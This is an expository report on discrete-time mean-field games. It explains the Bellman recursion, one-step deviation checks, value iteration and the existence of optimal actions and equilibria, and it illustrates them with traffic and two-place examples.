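# Value recursion and equilibrium strategies in dynamic games with a mean-field state

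## What is a dynamic game with a shared aggregate state?

A dynamic game with a mean-field state is a mathematical model of many players who act repeatedly and affect one another only through a summary of the whole group. The summary may be the share of cars on each road, the spread of firms' capacities or the proportion of people who carry an infection. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, list many applications, including crowd movement, flocking, epidemics, energy production and finance. In all these models, a player who knew how the summary would develop could work out a best plan by reasoning backwards from the final period, but the summary's development depends on the plans that all the players follow.

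### The model

Take drivers who cross a city in the evening rush. Time runs in short steps t = 0, 1, …, T, and the last step T is the horizon. At each step before T a driver has an own state s, the stretch of road where the car is, and picks an action a, the stretch to try for next. The aggregate m is the fraction of all drivers on each stretch. The stage payoff r(s,a,m) is what the driver gains or loses in a single step, e.g. fuel, effort and the annoyance of a jam. The transition law q(·|s,a,m) gives the probability of each possible next state, so that q(s′|s,a,m) is the chance of being at s′ one step later. When time runs out the driver collects a terminal payoff g, which might be a large sum for being at home and nothing otherwise. (In some models g depends on the final aggregate as well as on the final own state.) The driver's total payoff is the expected value of

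Σ r(s_t, a_t, m_t) + g(s_T), where the sum runs over t = 0, …, T−1.

Congestion can enter through r or through q. In the crowd-motion example of Laurière and colleagues, a dense region either demands extra effort from a walker, which is modeled in r, or slows the walker down, which is modeled in q. Many models allow congestion only in r. They are easier to handle because other players then don't affect where a player's own action leads. *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (Saldi, Başar and Raginsky, 2016) allows congestion in both.

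When firms sell the same good, the aggregate consists of their actions. In the standard Cournot model, a firm that produces quantity a when average output is ā receives the payoff a·p(ā) − c(a), where p is the market price and c is the cost of production. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (Tembine, 2018) includes this payoff among its examples. The game becomes dynamic if each firm has a capacity that changes with investment. For such games, m must be the joint distribution of states and actions, not of states alone.

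The action can also be a list of probabilities. In *Discrete mean field games*, Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2009) let each player choose the probability of moving to each state, so that q(s′|s,a,m) = a(s′). The games in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* by Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz (2025) have the same form. In both works, as in much of the literature, players minimise costs. This report restates such results in terms of payoffs, reversing the sign and replacing the infimum with a supremum.

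With n players the aggregate is an empirical distribution, i.e. a head count divided by n:

m_t(s) = (number of players in state s at time t) / n.

If three of five drivers take a bridge and two take a tunnel, the fractions on the two routes are m = (0.6, 0.4). If one driver then switches from the bridge to the tunnel, m becomes (0.4, 0.6). Among 5,000 drivers, a single switch changes each fraction by only 0.0002. Some authors leave the player being studied out of the count. Höfer and colleagues, for example, follow one "tagged" player and the distribution of all the others.

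For a continuum of players, m is a probability distribution over states. The number m(s) is both the share of the population in state s and the probability that a randomly drawn player is in that state. We can use this distribution without constructing the infinitely many individual players, which avoids the measurability questions raised by a continuum of independent random variables. For Laurière and colleagues, a main advantage of the mean field approach is that it needs only one representative player who faces a distribution.

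The aggregate moves because the players move. If every player in state s takes action a with probability π_t(a|s), the next distribution in the continuum is

m_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a m_t(s) π_t(a|s) q(s′|s,a,m_t).

This formula is deterministic, although each individual's path is random. With finitely many players, the right-hand side is only the expected value of the next distribution, given the present one. In the model of Höfer and colleagues, the numbers of players who move from one state to each of the others follow a multinomial distribution, like the counts of each face over repeated throws of a loaded die.

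### Minor players and a major player

In the model, a driver's payoff can depend on how many others are on the bridge but not on which ones. Tembine calls this property indistinguishability. It means that a payoff does not change when one permutes the labels of the minor players, the many interchangeable players who each have little or no influence on the aggregate. This is easy to check, since swapping players two at a time is enough. Such a payoff can depend on the other players only through the empirical distribution of their states, so a single m can replace the list of everyone's states.

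Players can be indistinguishable without being identical. Laurière and colleagues call a game "symmetric" if the other players matter only through their distribution, and "homogeneous" if all players also have the same r and q. Traffic with lorries and cars could be symmetric without being homogeneous. Such a game can usually be made homogeneous by including the vehicle type in each player's own state.

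A single player can have a large effect on the others even when all players are indistinguishable. In an example of Tembine's, n players each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and everyone receives the product of all the efforts. Relabelling the players changes nothing, yet one player who chooses 0 reduces everyone's payoff to zero, however large n is. *A short course on Mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, 2021) gives a sufficient condition for the payoffs to approach a continuous function of the distribution as n grows, at least along a subsequence. The payoffs must stay within a common bound for every n, and a small change in the distribution must produce a small change in payoff, at a rate that does not depend on n. The largest of n numbers is a symmetric function that fails this condition, because one outlier in a million can determine the maximum while barely changing the distribution.

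A major player is a single player whose choices affect all the others, no matter how numerous they are. A road authority that sets the toll on the bridge is an example. The drivers are indistinguishable from one another but not from the authority. In Tembine's model, the major player is a designer who makes one decision, whether to propose the game to the minor players. The designer's payoff may be the overall performance of the minor players. Once the designer has proposed the game, only the minor players act. The problem is harder when an authority resets the toll every few minutes, because the drivers must then forecast the authority's choices as well as one another's.

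### Strategies and equilibrium

A strategy π specifies what a player does at each time in every situation the player can recognise. It may give one action (a pure strategy) or a probability for each of several actions (a mixed strategy). How much the player can recognise is a modelling assumption that makes a considerable difference.

The simplest strategies, π_t(a|s), depend only on the time and the player's own state. For example, a driver who is on the ring road at twenty to six heads for the bridge. A strategy π_t(a|s,m) also depends on the current aggregate m, so the driver heads for the bridge unless more than half of the traffic is already there. *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022) calls such strategies "population-dependent policies". The most general strategies depend on the full history, which in the model of Saldi and colleagues consists of the player's own past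 states and actions and all the past aggregates. A driver with such a strategy could avoid the bridge now because it was jammed an hour ago.

The meaning of "Markov" varies between papers. Saldi and colleagues reserve it for strategies that depend only on time and the player's own state, whereas the Markov perfect equilibria of Höfer and colleagues use strategies that also depend on the aggregate state.

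Whether the richer strategies are worth having depends on whether the aggregate's path is predictable. If the whole path is known in advance, a player can tell what m_t is from the time alone. For that case, Saldi and colleagues prove that in a discounted infinite-horizon game, no history-dependent strategy does better than the best that strategies based only on time and own state can achieve. With a handful of players, the path is random, and a driver who ignores the current m_t discards information. Laurière and colleagues add that restricting everyone to own-state strategies leads in general to different equilibria.

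The notion of equilibrium is that of Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, whose theory assumes that the players form no coalitions and decide separately. A best response is a strategy that is optimal for one player when the behaviour of the others stays as it is. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of the rest, so nobody gains by deviating alone. A symmetric equilibrium asks for one strategy that everybody uses. Write R(π′; π) for the total payoff of a player who uses π′ while all the others use π. Then π is a symmetric equilibrium if

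R(π; π) ≥ R(π′; π) for every strategy π′ open to the player.

Ten drivers each choose between a tunnel and a bridge on a single morning. The tunnel always takes 20 minutes, the bridge takes 10 minutes plus 2 for each driver on it, and a driver's payoff is minus the travel time. Five drivers on each route is a Nash equilibrium, because a sixth driver on the bridge would need 22 minutes and one who switched from the bridge to the tunnel would still need 20. This equilibrium is not symmetric, since the drivers choose different routes. In a symmetric equilibrium, each driver takes the bridge with the same probability p, which must make the two routes equally good on average, so 10 + 2(1 + 9p) = 20 and p = 4/9. If there are n drivers and the bridge takes 10 + 20m minutes when a fraction m of them use it, then p = (n−2)/(2(n−1)), which approaches 1/2 as n grows. With a continuum of drivers, p is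 exactly 1/2, because a single driver adds nothing to m.

Cardaliaguet remarks that equilibria in pure strategies rarely exist, so the randomising in this example is typical. Cardaliaguet also proves that every symmetric one-shot game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs has a symmetric equilibrium in mixed strategies.

An equilibrium in a dynamic game can require players to act optimally at later times as well as at the start. The symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium of Höfer and colleagues is a single rule that depends on time, a player's own state and the distribution of the other players' states. The rule is a best response to itself from every time, own state and distribution, including those that players would never reach if they all followed it.

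A player finds a best response by holding the other players' strategies fixed, which leaves a problem with one decision-maker. Bellman's principle of optimality applies to this problem: whatever the first action and the state it leads to, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from that state onward. The player can therefore solve for the last decision first and work backward through time. This procedure is the Bellman recursion for the value V, the highest expected payoff attainable from a given time and state.

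### Origins

Traffic was among the first subjects of this kind of theory. In *Large-scale games in large-scale systems*, Tembine (2011) cites Wardrop's 1952 work on transport networks, which modelled a continuum of identical travellers in a stationary, deterministic setting. Economists then developed one-shot games with a continuum of players. Cardaliaguet credits Aumann with the seminal work on these games, and Schmeidler and later Mas-Colell with the notion of non-cooperative equilibrium in them.

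*Anonymous Sequential Games* (Jovanovic and Rosenthal, working paper 1986, journal article 1988) introduced time and individual states. Each player's payoff and random move to a new state depend on the player's own state and action and on the joint distribution of the other players' states and actions. The paper's existence theorem covers aggregates that evolve deterministically, and *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Bergin and Bernhardt, 1989) extended it to random aggregates. The model is still in use, and *A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts* (2015) studies how well its equilibria work in games with a large but finite number of players.

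Lasry and Lions introduced the name "mean field game" later, around 2005. *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007) takes the name from statistical physics and considers a very large number of rational players with limited information, each of whom chooses based on global quantities that result from everyone's actions. Huang, Malhamé and Caines independently developed related ideas at about the same time. They called the central condition the Nash certainty equivalence principle, which requires each individual's movement to be consistent with the population behaviour that the individual assumed. Both groups worked in continuous time, where the value and the distribution satisfy differential equations.

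Gomes and colleagues adapted the theory to discrete time and a finite number of states. A solution of their game gives, for each time, the distribution of players across the states and the value of being in each state. In an ordinary control problem, one usually needs only the terminal payoff to start calculating. This game also requires the initial distribution, because the distribution is computed forward from time 0 while the value is computed backward from T.

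## How does one player compute the best plan when the aggregate's path is known?

Suppose a driver knows, for every step of the evening, what fraction of the traffic will be on each stretch of road. The path m_0, …, m_T is then fixed data, because one driver in a continuum cannot change it. The driver faces a Markov decision problem whose stage payoff r(s,a,m_t) and transition law q(·|s,a,m_t) may vary over time in a way the driver knows in advance. Saldi and colleagues remark that mean-field games are control problems for one agent with a constraint on the distribution of the state, rather than games in the strict sense. The constraint is not used until the end of the calculation.

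### From whole strategies to single actions

Write J_t(s;π) for the expected payoff from time t onward of a player who is in state s and uses strategy π:

J_t(s;π) = E[ Σ r(s_k, a_k, m_k) + g(s_T, m_T) | s_t = s ], where the sum runs over k = t, …, T−1.

The value is the supremum of this payoff over all strategies, V_t(s) = sup_π J_t(s;π). At time T there is nothing left to decide, so V_T(s) = g(s,m_T). Tembine starts from the same definition and passes directly to the Bellman recursion, which for a known path is

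V_t(s) = sup_a [ r(s,a,m_t) + Σ_{s′} q(s′|s,a,m_t) V_{t+1}(s′) ].

The first supremum ranges over complete strategies and the second over single actions. Two inequalities show that they agree.

For the first, split the payoff of any strategy π into today's part and the rest:

J_t(s;π) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) [ r(s,a,m_t) + Σ_{s′} q(s′|s,a,m_t) J_{t+1}(s′;π) ].

No continuation is worth more than V_{t+1}(s′), so replacing J_{t+1} with V_{t+1} cannot lower the right-hand side. The result is an average over actions, which cannot exceed the supremum over actions. Hence no strategy earns more than the right-hand side of the recursion, so V_t(s) cannot exceed it either.

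For the second, take any action a and any ε > 0. After choosing a, the player sees the new state s′ and can then follow a plan whose value is within ε of V_{t+1}(s′). Such a plan exists because V_{t+1}(s′) is a supremum. The action and the continuation together form a strategy worth at least r(s,a,m_t) + Σ q(s′|s,a,m_t) V_{t+1}(s′) − ε, so V_t(s) is at least that large. Since a and ε were arbitrary, V_t(s) is no less than the right-hand side of the recursion. This step relies on the player's freedom to choose a different continuation for each s′. A player who had to commit to a fixed list of actions at the start would in general earn less.

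(Whether some action attains the supremum is a separate question, which a later section takes up. With finitely many actions, one always does.)

The recursion takes far less work than comparing every strategy. With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 decision times, the number of pure strategies that depend on time and the player's own state is 3^200, which has 96 digits. The recursion needs only 600 evaluations, one for each action in each state at each time.

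Streufert (2023), in *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game*, points out that the Bellman equation combines two conditions. The first is that today's action is optimal given tomorrow's value. The second is that today's value follows from today's action and tomorrow's value. The second condition holds for any strategy if that strategy's own payoffs J_t replace V_t, so only the first makes the strategy a best response.

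### A game with two places

In this example, a player can be in one of two places, A or B, and decides whether to move at t = 0 and t = 1, with T = 2. The player's payoff in each period is minus the share of players in the player's place, with a further 0.2 subtracted if the player moves. A move takes effect in the next period. The terminal payoff is minus the share in the player's place at T. The player expects 80% of the population to be in A at all times, so m_t(A) = 0.8 and m_t(B) = 0.2 for t = 0, 1, 2.

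The terminal payoffs give V_2 = (−0.8, −0.2), with A listed first. The rest follows by comparing two numbers at a time:

| Time | Place | Stay | Move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.8 − 0.8 = −1.6 | −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 1 | B | −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4 | −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2 | −0.4 |
| 0 | A | −0.8 − 1.2 = −2.0 | −1.0 − 0.4 = −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0 | B | −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6 | −0.4 − 1.2 = −1.6 | −0.6 |

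So V_1 = (−1.2, −0.4) and V_0 = (−1.4, −0.6). Everyone in A should move at once, and everyone in B should stay.

The example is small enough to check the recursion against the supremum over whole plans. Starting from A, a player who moves at time 0 and then stays gets −1.4. Waiting and moving at time 1 gives −2.0, moving there and back gives −2.2, and never moving gives −2.4. The highest of these four values is −1.4, which matches the result of the recursion.

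A player in A decides by comparing the cost of moving, 0.2, with the gap V_{t+1}(B) − V_{t+1}(A), which is 0.6 at time 1 and 0.8 at time 0. Adding the same constant to every terminal payoff adds that constant to every earlier value, so the gaps and the choices stay the same. Gomes and colleagues use this fact to treat two value functions that differ by a constant as the same.

The best action can depend on the date even though the aggregate never changes. If we raise the cost of moving to 1, a player in A now stays at time 1, because one period in B saves only 0.6. At time 0 the same player moves, because two periods in B save 1.2.

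### Why one-step deviations are enough

To verify that a given strategy π is optimal, one need not compare it with every alternative. It is enough that no player can gain, at any time and in any state, by taking a different action once and returning to π afterward. In symbols, the test is

r(s,a,m_t) + Σ_{s′} q(s′|s,a,m_t) J_{t+1}(s′;π) ≤ J_t(s;π) for every t, s and a.

The proof works backward. At T every strategy yields g, so none beats π. Now suppose that from time t+1 onward no strategy π′ beats π in any state. Then

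J_t(s;π′) = Σ_a π′_t(a|s) [ r(s,a,m_t) + Σ_{s′} q(s′|s,a,m_t) J_{t+1}(s′;π′) ]
≤ Σ_a π′_t(a|s) [ r(s,a,m_t) + Σ_{s′} q(s′|s,a,m_t) J_{t+1}(s′;π) ]
≤ J_t(s;π).

The first inequality follows from the assumption about time t+1, and the second follows from the one-step test. So π′ does not beat π from time t either, and repeating the argument extends this result back to time 0.

Game theorists know this result as the one-shot deviation principle. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) proves a version of it by dismantling a supposedly profitable deviation from the end. The last change in the deviation is itself a one-step change, so undoing it costs the player nothing. The change before it then becomes the last one, and so on, until a single profitable change is left, which contradicts the test. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect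 information* (2022) uses the principle to prove that backward induction in such games produces all the subgame-perfect equilibria and nothing else. (An equilibrium is subgame perfect if it remains an equilibrium from every point of the game onward.)

The test has to cover states that the player would never visit. In the two-place game with a moving cost of 0.2, a strategy might prescribe staying in A at time 0 and moving at time 1 from either place. A player who starts in A and follows it gets −2.0. Moving at time 0 and then following the strategy takes the player to B and straight back, for −2.2, so no one-step deviation at time 0 helps. Yet moving at time 0 and then staying in B yields −1.4. The strategy's mistake is leaving B at time 1, where the one-step deviation of staying would gain 0.8. A player who starts in A and follows the strategy is never in B at time 1, so checking only the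 states on that player's route would miss the mistake.

Results differ on whether an optimal strategy must select a maximising action in every state. Höfer and colleagues state that a strategy is optimal from every time and state if and only if it selects a maximising action at every time and state. A weaker condition is enough for a player who cares only about the total payoff from the initial distribution. *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time* (2026) argues that a better action in some state would strictly raise this total only if the player reaches that state with positive probability. Saldi and colleagues similarly require that, with probability one, the player's state and action at each time form a maximising pair.

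The best plan can also be computed by linear programming. Let ρ_t(s,a) be the probability that the player is in s and takes a at time t. The total payoff and the constraints linking each period's probabilities to the next are all linear in ρ. *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (2026) uses this to show that finding a best response to a fixed path is a linear program. If the player starts in A with probability 0.8, the program's optimal value for the two-place game is 0.8·(−1.4) + 0.2·(−0.6) = −1.24. The optimal ρ puts no probability on being in A at time 1, so this method also leaves open what a player there should do, whereas the recursion determines it.

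### No last period, constant aggregate

If the game never ends, there is no terminal payoff from which to work backward. The one-step test can also fail. Suppose a player earns 1 by saying "yes" at every date forever, and 0 otherwise. Always saying "no" passes the test because a single "yes" earns nothing, yet always saying "yes" would earn 1. Streufert shows that having no profitable deviation within a single stage is still enough under lower-convergence, a condition that the losses still possible shrink to zero as play proceeds. The example violates this condition because the player can lose the whole payoff at any date, however late.

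Discounting removes the problem when stage payoffs are bounded. Let a payoff t periods ahead count for δ^t of its amount, with 0 < δ < 1, and suppose first that the aggregate is a constant m. The problem then looks the same at every date, so the value depends on the state alone and satisfies V = BV, where the Bellman operator B turns one function of the state into another:

(BV)(s) = sup_a [ r(s,a,m) + δ Σ_{s′} q(s′|s,a,m) V(s′) ].

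Measure the distance ‖V − W‖ between two such functions by their largest difference in any state. Two suprema over the same actions cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the terms, i.e. |sup_a x_a − sup_a y_a| ≤ sup_a |x_a − y_a|. In the difference between BV and BW the stage payoffs cancel, and what remains is δ times an average of V − W. Therefore

‖BV − BW‖ ≤ δ ‖V − W‖.

An operator with this property is a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, B has exactly one bounded fixed point V*, which is the player's value. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) proves the contraction inequality in the same way for a controller that observes the state only coarsely.

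The theorem also supplies a method, value iteration, which starts from any bounded V^0 and repeatedly computes V^k = BV^{k−1}. After k rounds, the error is at most δ^k times the initial error. *Bench-MFG* (2026), a set of test problems for learning algorithms, computes best responses to a constant aggregate this way. It starts from V^0 = 0, applies the operator a fixed number of times and then selects a maximising action in each state. With that starting point, V^k is the value of a k-period game with no terminal payoff, so each round of value iteration adds one period to a backward induction.

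Since V* is unknown, a player needs a way to judge the error from the computed numbers alone. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives the bound

‖V* − V^k‖ ≤ δ/(1−δ) · ‖V^k − V^{k−1}‖.

To see why, let d be the distance from V^{k−1} to V*. By the triangle inequality, d is at most the last change plus the distance from V^k to V*. The distance from V^k to V* is at most δd by the contraction property, so d is at most the last change divided by 1−δ. The error of V^k is therefore at most δ/(1−δ) times the last change.

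Play the two-place game forever with δ = 0.9, a moving cost of 0.2 and 80% of the population always in A. A player in B stays there and gets V*(B) = −0.2/(1−0.9) = −2. A player in A moves at once, so V*(A) = −1.0 + 0.9·(−2) = −2.8. Value iteration from zero gives

V^1 = (−0.8, −0.2), V^2 = (−1.18, −0.38), V^3 = (−1.342, −0.542).

Both numbers changed by 0.162 between the last two rounds, so the error is at most 9 × 0.162 = 1.458, which here equals the true error. Bringing the error below 0.01 takes 51 rounds. However, the gap between the two places is already at its correct level of 0.8 in the second round, and a player who chose actions using V^1 would choose correctly.

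This pattern helps to explain why value iteration often converges much sooner than its worst-case bound suggests. As Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) recount in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, Howard showed in 1960 that the error shrinks by at least the factor δ per round, and in the worst case no faster. A patient player may therefore need many rounds. Cutting the guaranteed error to a hundredth of its initial size takes 44 rounds at δ = 0.9, but 459 at δ = 0.99 and 4,603 at δ = 0.999. Mustafin and colleagues measure the error by its spread, the difference between its largest and smallest entries, which ignores any constant common to all states. They prove that the spread shrinks at a rate strictly faster than δ if there is a single optimal strategy and a player who follows it ends up in the same set of recurring states from any starting point. The two-place game meets this condition, since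 everyone ends up in B. Actions depend only on differences between values, so the spread is the more relevant measure for a player who wants a plan rather than a forecast of the payoff.

All of this assumes that the player knows r and q. Reinforcement learning instead estimates values from observed transitions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has weaker convergence guarantees, and reports simulations in which exact dynamic programming, where feasible, generally did at least as well.

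### No last period, moving aggregate

When m_t changes over time, one function of the state no longer suffices. Suppose the crowd in the two-place game alternates, with 80% in A at even dates and 80% in B at odd dates. A player in A at an even date should stay, because A is about to empty. At an odd date the same player should leave. With δ = 0.9, being in A is worth −4.4 at even dates and −4 at odd ones. The value must therefore carry the date:

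V_t(s) = sup_a [ r(s,a,m_t) + δ Σ_{s′} q(s′|s,a,m_t) V_{t+1}(s′) ] for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Each date now has its own Bellman operator. Saldi and colleagues show that each operator is a contraction, and then combine them into one operator on the entire sequence (V_0, V_1, …). This operator is also a contraction in a suitably weighted distance, so the sequence of values is its unique fixed point.

The dated recursion has a unique solution only among sequences that do not grow too fast. If (V_t) is a solution, so is V_t + cδ^{−t} for any constant c, because discounting offsets the growth of the added term. When c is positive, this term represents a gain that the player always expects but never receives. Saldi and colleagues exclude such solutions by limiting the size of the functions they allow. Streufert similarly requires a value to lie between the worst and best payoffs still attainable.

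To compute the plan, one can cut the horizon at a distant date K, set V_K = 0 and work backward. If no stage payoff exceeds M in absolute value, the payoffs from K onward are worth at most M/(1−δ) at that date, so the error at time 0 is at most δ^K·M/(1−δ). In the two-place game M is at most 1.2, so with δ = 0.9 a cut at K = 68 keeps the error below 0.01.

### A best response to a conjecture

The recursion gives the player a best response to the assumed path, whether or not that path will occur. The calculation is the same whether the path is a sound forecast or an extrapolation from yesterday's traffic.

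In the two-period game, the assumed path does not occur if all players reason the same way. Everyone in A moves at time 0 and everyone in B stays, so the share in A falls from 80% to zero and B holds the entire population at times 1 and 2. A player who left A expecting a total of −1.4 receives −1.0 − 1 − 1 = −3.0, whereas a player who stayed in A would have received −0.8. Each player solved the individual problem correctly for the assumed path, but their combined decisions produced a different path.

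Saldi and colleagues define two mappings. The first, Φ, assigns to each path the set of strategies that are optimal against it, and the recursion computes this mapping. The second, Λ, assigns to each strategy the path that results when everyone uses it. A mean-field equilibrium is a strategy π and a path m with π in Φ(m) and m = Λ(π). The strategy "move out of A at once", paired with the path "80% in A at all times", meets only the first condition.

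## When does the supremum over actions give an actual strategy?

In the Bellman recursion, V_t(s) is a supremum over actions, i.e. the smallest number that no action's payoff exceeds. It is a maximum only if some action attains it. Suppose a player may choose any number a strictly between 0 and 1 and receives a. The value of this problem is the supremum, 1, but no action is optimal because choosing (1+a)/2 would always earn more than choosing a.

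### Actions that are nearly optimal

Write Q_t(s,a) for the bracket in the recursion, r(s,a,m_t) + Σ_{s′} q(s′|s,a,m_t) V_{t+1}(s′). Suppose that at each time t, and in every state, a strategy π selects an action for which Q_t(s,a) is within ε_t of V_t(s). The total loss is then at most the sum of these shortfalls:

J_t(s;π) ≥ V_t(s) − (ε_t + ε_{t+1} + … + ε_{T−1}).

The proof works backward from T, where the loss is zero. If the bound holds from t+1 onward, then replacing V_{t+1} with J_{t+1} in the bracket lowers its value by at most ε_{t+1} + … + ε_{T−1}, and the choice at time t loses at most a further ε_t. A player with 20 decisions who accepts a total loss of 0.01 can give up 0.0005 at each.

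With discounting and no last period, a shortfall of ε at every date lowers the total payoff by at most ε + δε + δ²ε + … = ε/(1−δ). Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, uses this bound to set the per-period shortfall from a target total loss. A player facing a constant aggregate can lose no more than ε in total by using one fixed rule that comes within ε(1−δ) of the supremum in every state. The bound cannot be improved in general. If the player above chooses a number in every period and δ = 0.9, the value is 10. Always choosing 0.999 yields 9.99, so a shortfall of 0.001 per period lowers the total by exactly 0.01.

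### When a best action exists

With finitely many actions, a maximiser always exists. With infinitely many, the standard sufficient conditions are that the action set is compact and that Q_t(s,a) is continuous in a. Compactness ensures that any sequence of actions whose payoffs approach the supremum has a subsequence converging to an action in the set, and continuity ensures that this action attains the supremum. In the opening example, such a sequence converges to 1, which the player may not choose.

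If the action set is compact, some action attains the supremum whenever the payoff is upper semicontinuous, which means that it can jump up at a limit point but not down. Compactness alone is not enough. Suppose a firm can set any price from 0 to 1, has no costs, and sells one unit if it undercuts the going price m > 0, half a unit if it matches m, and nothing if it charges more. The supremum of its revenue is m, but the firm earns less than m at every price because revenue drops to m/2 when the price reaches m. If all customers chose this firm when prices were equal, revenue would be upper semicontinuous and charging m would be optimal, although revenue would still be discontinuous there.

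Q_t also contains tomorrow's value, so V_{t+1} must be regular enough for the same argument to work at date t. Saldi and colleagues assume a compact action set, a continuous stage payoff and a weakly continuous transition law. Weak continuity means that the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state varies continuously with s, a and m. A car that moves from s to exactly s + a satisfies this condition, even though the probability of any particular location jumps between 0 and 1 as a varies. Under these assumptions, each Bellman operator maps continuous functions to continuous functions, so a maximiser exists at every date.

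### Choosing in every state at once

A strategy needs an action for every state. With finitely many states, a player can pick one maximiser in each. If the state is a position on a line or an amount of wealth, the choices must also form a measurable function of the state, because the player's expected payoff and the next aggregate are both integrals over states. Suppose two actions are equally good everywhere. If players take the first on some non-measurable set of states and the second elsewhere, they choose a maximiser in every state, but the share of the population taking the first action may be undefined. A measurable selection of maximisers, such as taking the same action everywhere in this example, avoids the problem.

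The value itself can also fail to be measurable. Light recounts an example from Blackwell (1965), in which states and actions are both numbers from 0 to 1, and the payoff is 1 if the pair (s,a) belongs to a Borel set B and 0 otherwise. A Borel set is one that can be built from rectangles by countably many set operations. The one-period value is 1 in the states where some action earns 1, and 0 elsewhere. Those states form the projection of B onto the state axis, which for a suitable B is not Borel, so the value is not a Borel function. An optimal action still exists in every state, since the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1, but the next step of the recursion cannot use this value within the Borel framework.

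Continuity and compactness usually remove the difficulty. A selection theorem in *Average optimality for continuous-time Markov decision processes in polish spaces* assumes that the payoff is jointly measurable and continuous in the action, though not necessarily in the state. If each state also has a compact set of permitted actions and the permitted state-action pairs form a Borel set, then the maximum is measurable and some measurable function picks a maximising action in each state. Light's *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) uses a similar theorem for upper semicontinuous problems. Without such conditions, one can enlarge the class of strategies to the universally measurable ones, which have well-defined expectations under every probability distribution over states. Light shows that near-optimal strategies exist in this larger class for bounded problems of Blackwell's kind.

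When the permitted actions vary with the state, there may be no Borel strategy at all. *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control* (2013) notes that randomising does not help then. A Borel strategy does exist if the permitted state-action pairs form a Borel set and each state allows only countably many actions.

### Ties

When several actions attain the maximum, randomising among them leaves the value unchanged, because each gives the same value. The recursion therefore determines which actions a player may use but not how often to use each.

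Take the two-place game with its moving cost of 0.2, but shorten it to a single decision, so that T = 1. Again 80% of the population starts in A. Let x be the share that players expect there at time 1. For a player in A,

Q(stay) = −0.8 − x and Q(move) = −1.0 − (1 − x).

Moving is better if x > 0.6, and staying is better if x < 0.6. At x = 0.6 both are worth −1.4, and so is moving with any probability p. Players in B prefer to stay in B, so the share in A at time 1 will be 0.8(1−p), which equals the expected 0.6 only if p = 1/4. No player gains by choosing 1/4 over 0 or 1, so p is determined only by the requirement that the actual share match the expected one.

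*Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) gives an example in which players go left or right from a common starting point and then incur a penalty equal to the share of players who went the same way. In equilibrium they must go left with probability 1/2. Their action at the last date affects nothing, so infinitely many equilibrium strategies produce the same path.

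Ties are hard to avoid when there are finitely many actions. Neumann (2019), in *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space*, shows for a continuous-time model that either two actions tie at some population distribution or the same action is optimal at every distribution. If staying is better at one distribution and moving is better at another, the difference in value must be zero somewhere between them, because it changes continuously with the distribution.

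Neumann also shows that the randomised optimal strategies are exactly the mixtures of the deterministic optimal ones. Yet Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, in *Discrete Mean Field Games: Existence of Equilibria and Convergence*, warn that the set of best responses need not be convex, so a mixture of two best responses may not be a best response. The two results are compatible because Neumann's strategies are optimal from every state, whereas a best response may contain mistakes in states that the player never reaches. Suppose left and right are equally good first moves. One strategy goes left but would make a mistake on the right, and another does the reverse. Both are optimal from the start. A player who averages their action probabilities in every state will make a mistake half the time, whichever side they reach.

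### A unique maximiser and Berge's theorem

If Q_t(s,a) is strictly concave in a and the action set is convex, two actions cannot tie for the maximum, because the action halfway between them would be better than both. The recursion then determines the strategy completely. Randomising over finitely many actions does not produce strict concavity, since the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities.

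In the one-decision game, let a player in A choose the probability a of moving. The expected gain from the move, before its cost, is a(2x−1). With the original cost of 0.2a, the best choice jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes 0.6. If the cost is a²/2 instead, the best choice changes gradually with x and equals 2x−1 whenever x is at least 1/2. Requiring x = 0.8(1−a) then gives x = 8/13 and a = 3/13, and that a is each player's only best choice. Höfer and colleagues make an assumption of this kind. Since their players' actions are transition probabilities, the expected future value is linear in the action, and a strictly concave stage payoff is enough for a unique maximiser.

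Berge's maximum theorem (1959) describes in general how the maximisers change with the aggregate. If the action set is compact and the bracket is jointly continuous in the action and the aggregate, then the value is continuous in the aggregate and the set of maximisers is upper hemicontinuous. That is, if a^k is a maximiser at m^k, and if m^k → m and a^k → a, then a is a maximiser at m. This holds because a^k does at least as well as any fixed alternative b at every m^k, so by continuity a does at least as well as b at m.

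The set of maximisers can be larger at a limit point than at nearby points. With the original moving cost, the optimal probability of moving is 0 for x just below 0.6 and 1 for x just above, while at 0.6 every probability from 0 to 1 is optimal. The value is continuous there, but the equilibrium probability of 1/4 is not close to any probability that is optimal at a nearby x. If the maximiser is always unique, upper hemicontinuity reduces to ordinary continuity, so a small change in the aggregate changes the best response only slightly. Höfer and colleagues use this fact in their existence proof.

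Cui and Koeppl prove that fixing a rule for ties does not restore continuity if the rule always selects from a finite list of strategies, such as the deterministic ones. The map from the expected path to the resulting path is then either constant or not Lipschitz continuous. In the latter case, no fixed multiple of a change in the expected path bounds the change in the resulting path. Splitting ties evenly among the best actions does not help either. Under that rule, half the players leave A in the one-decision game when x = 0.6, and only 40% remain there.

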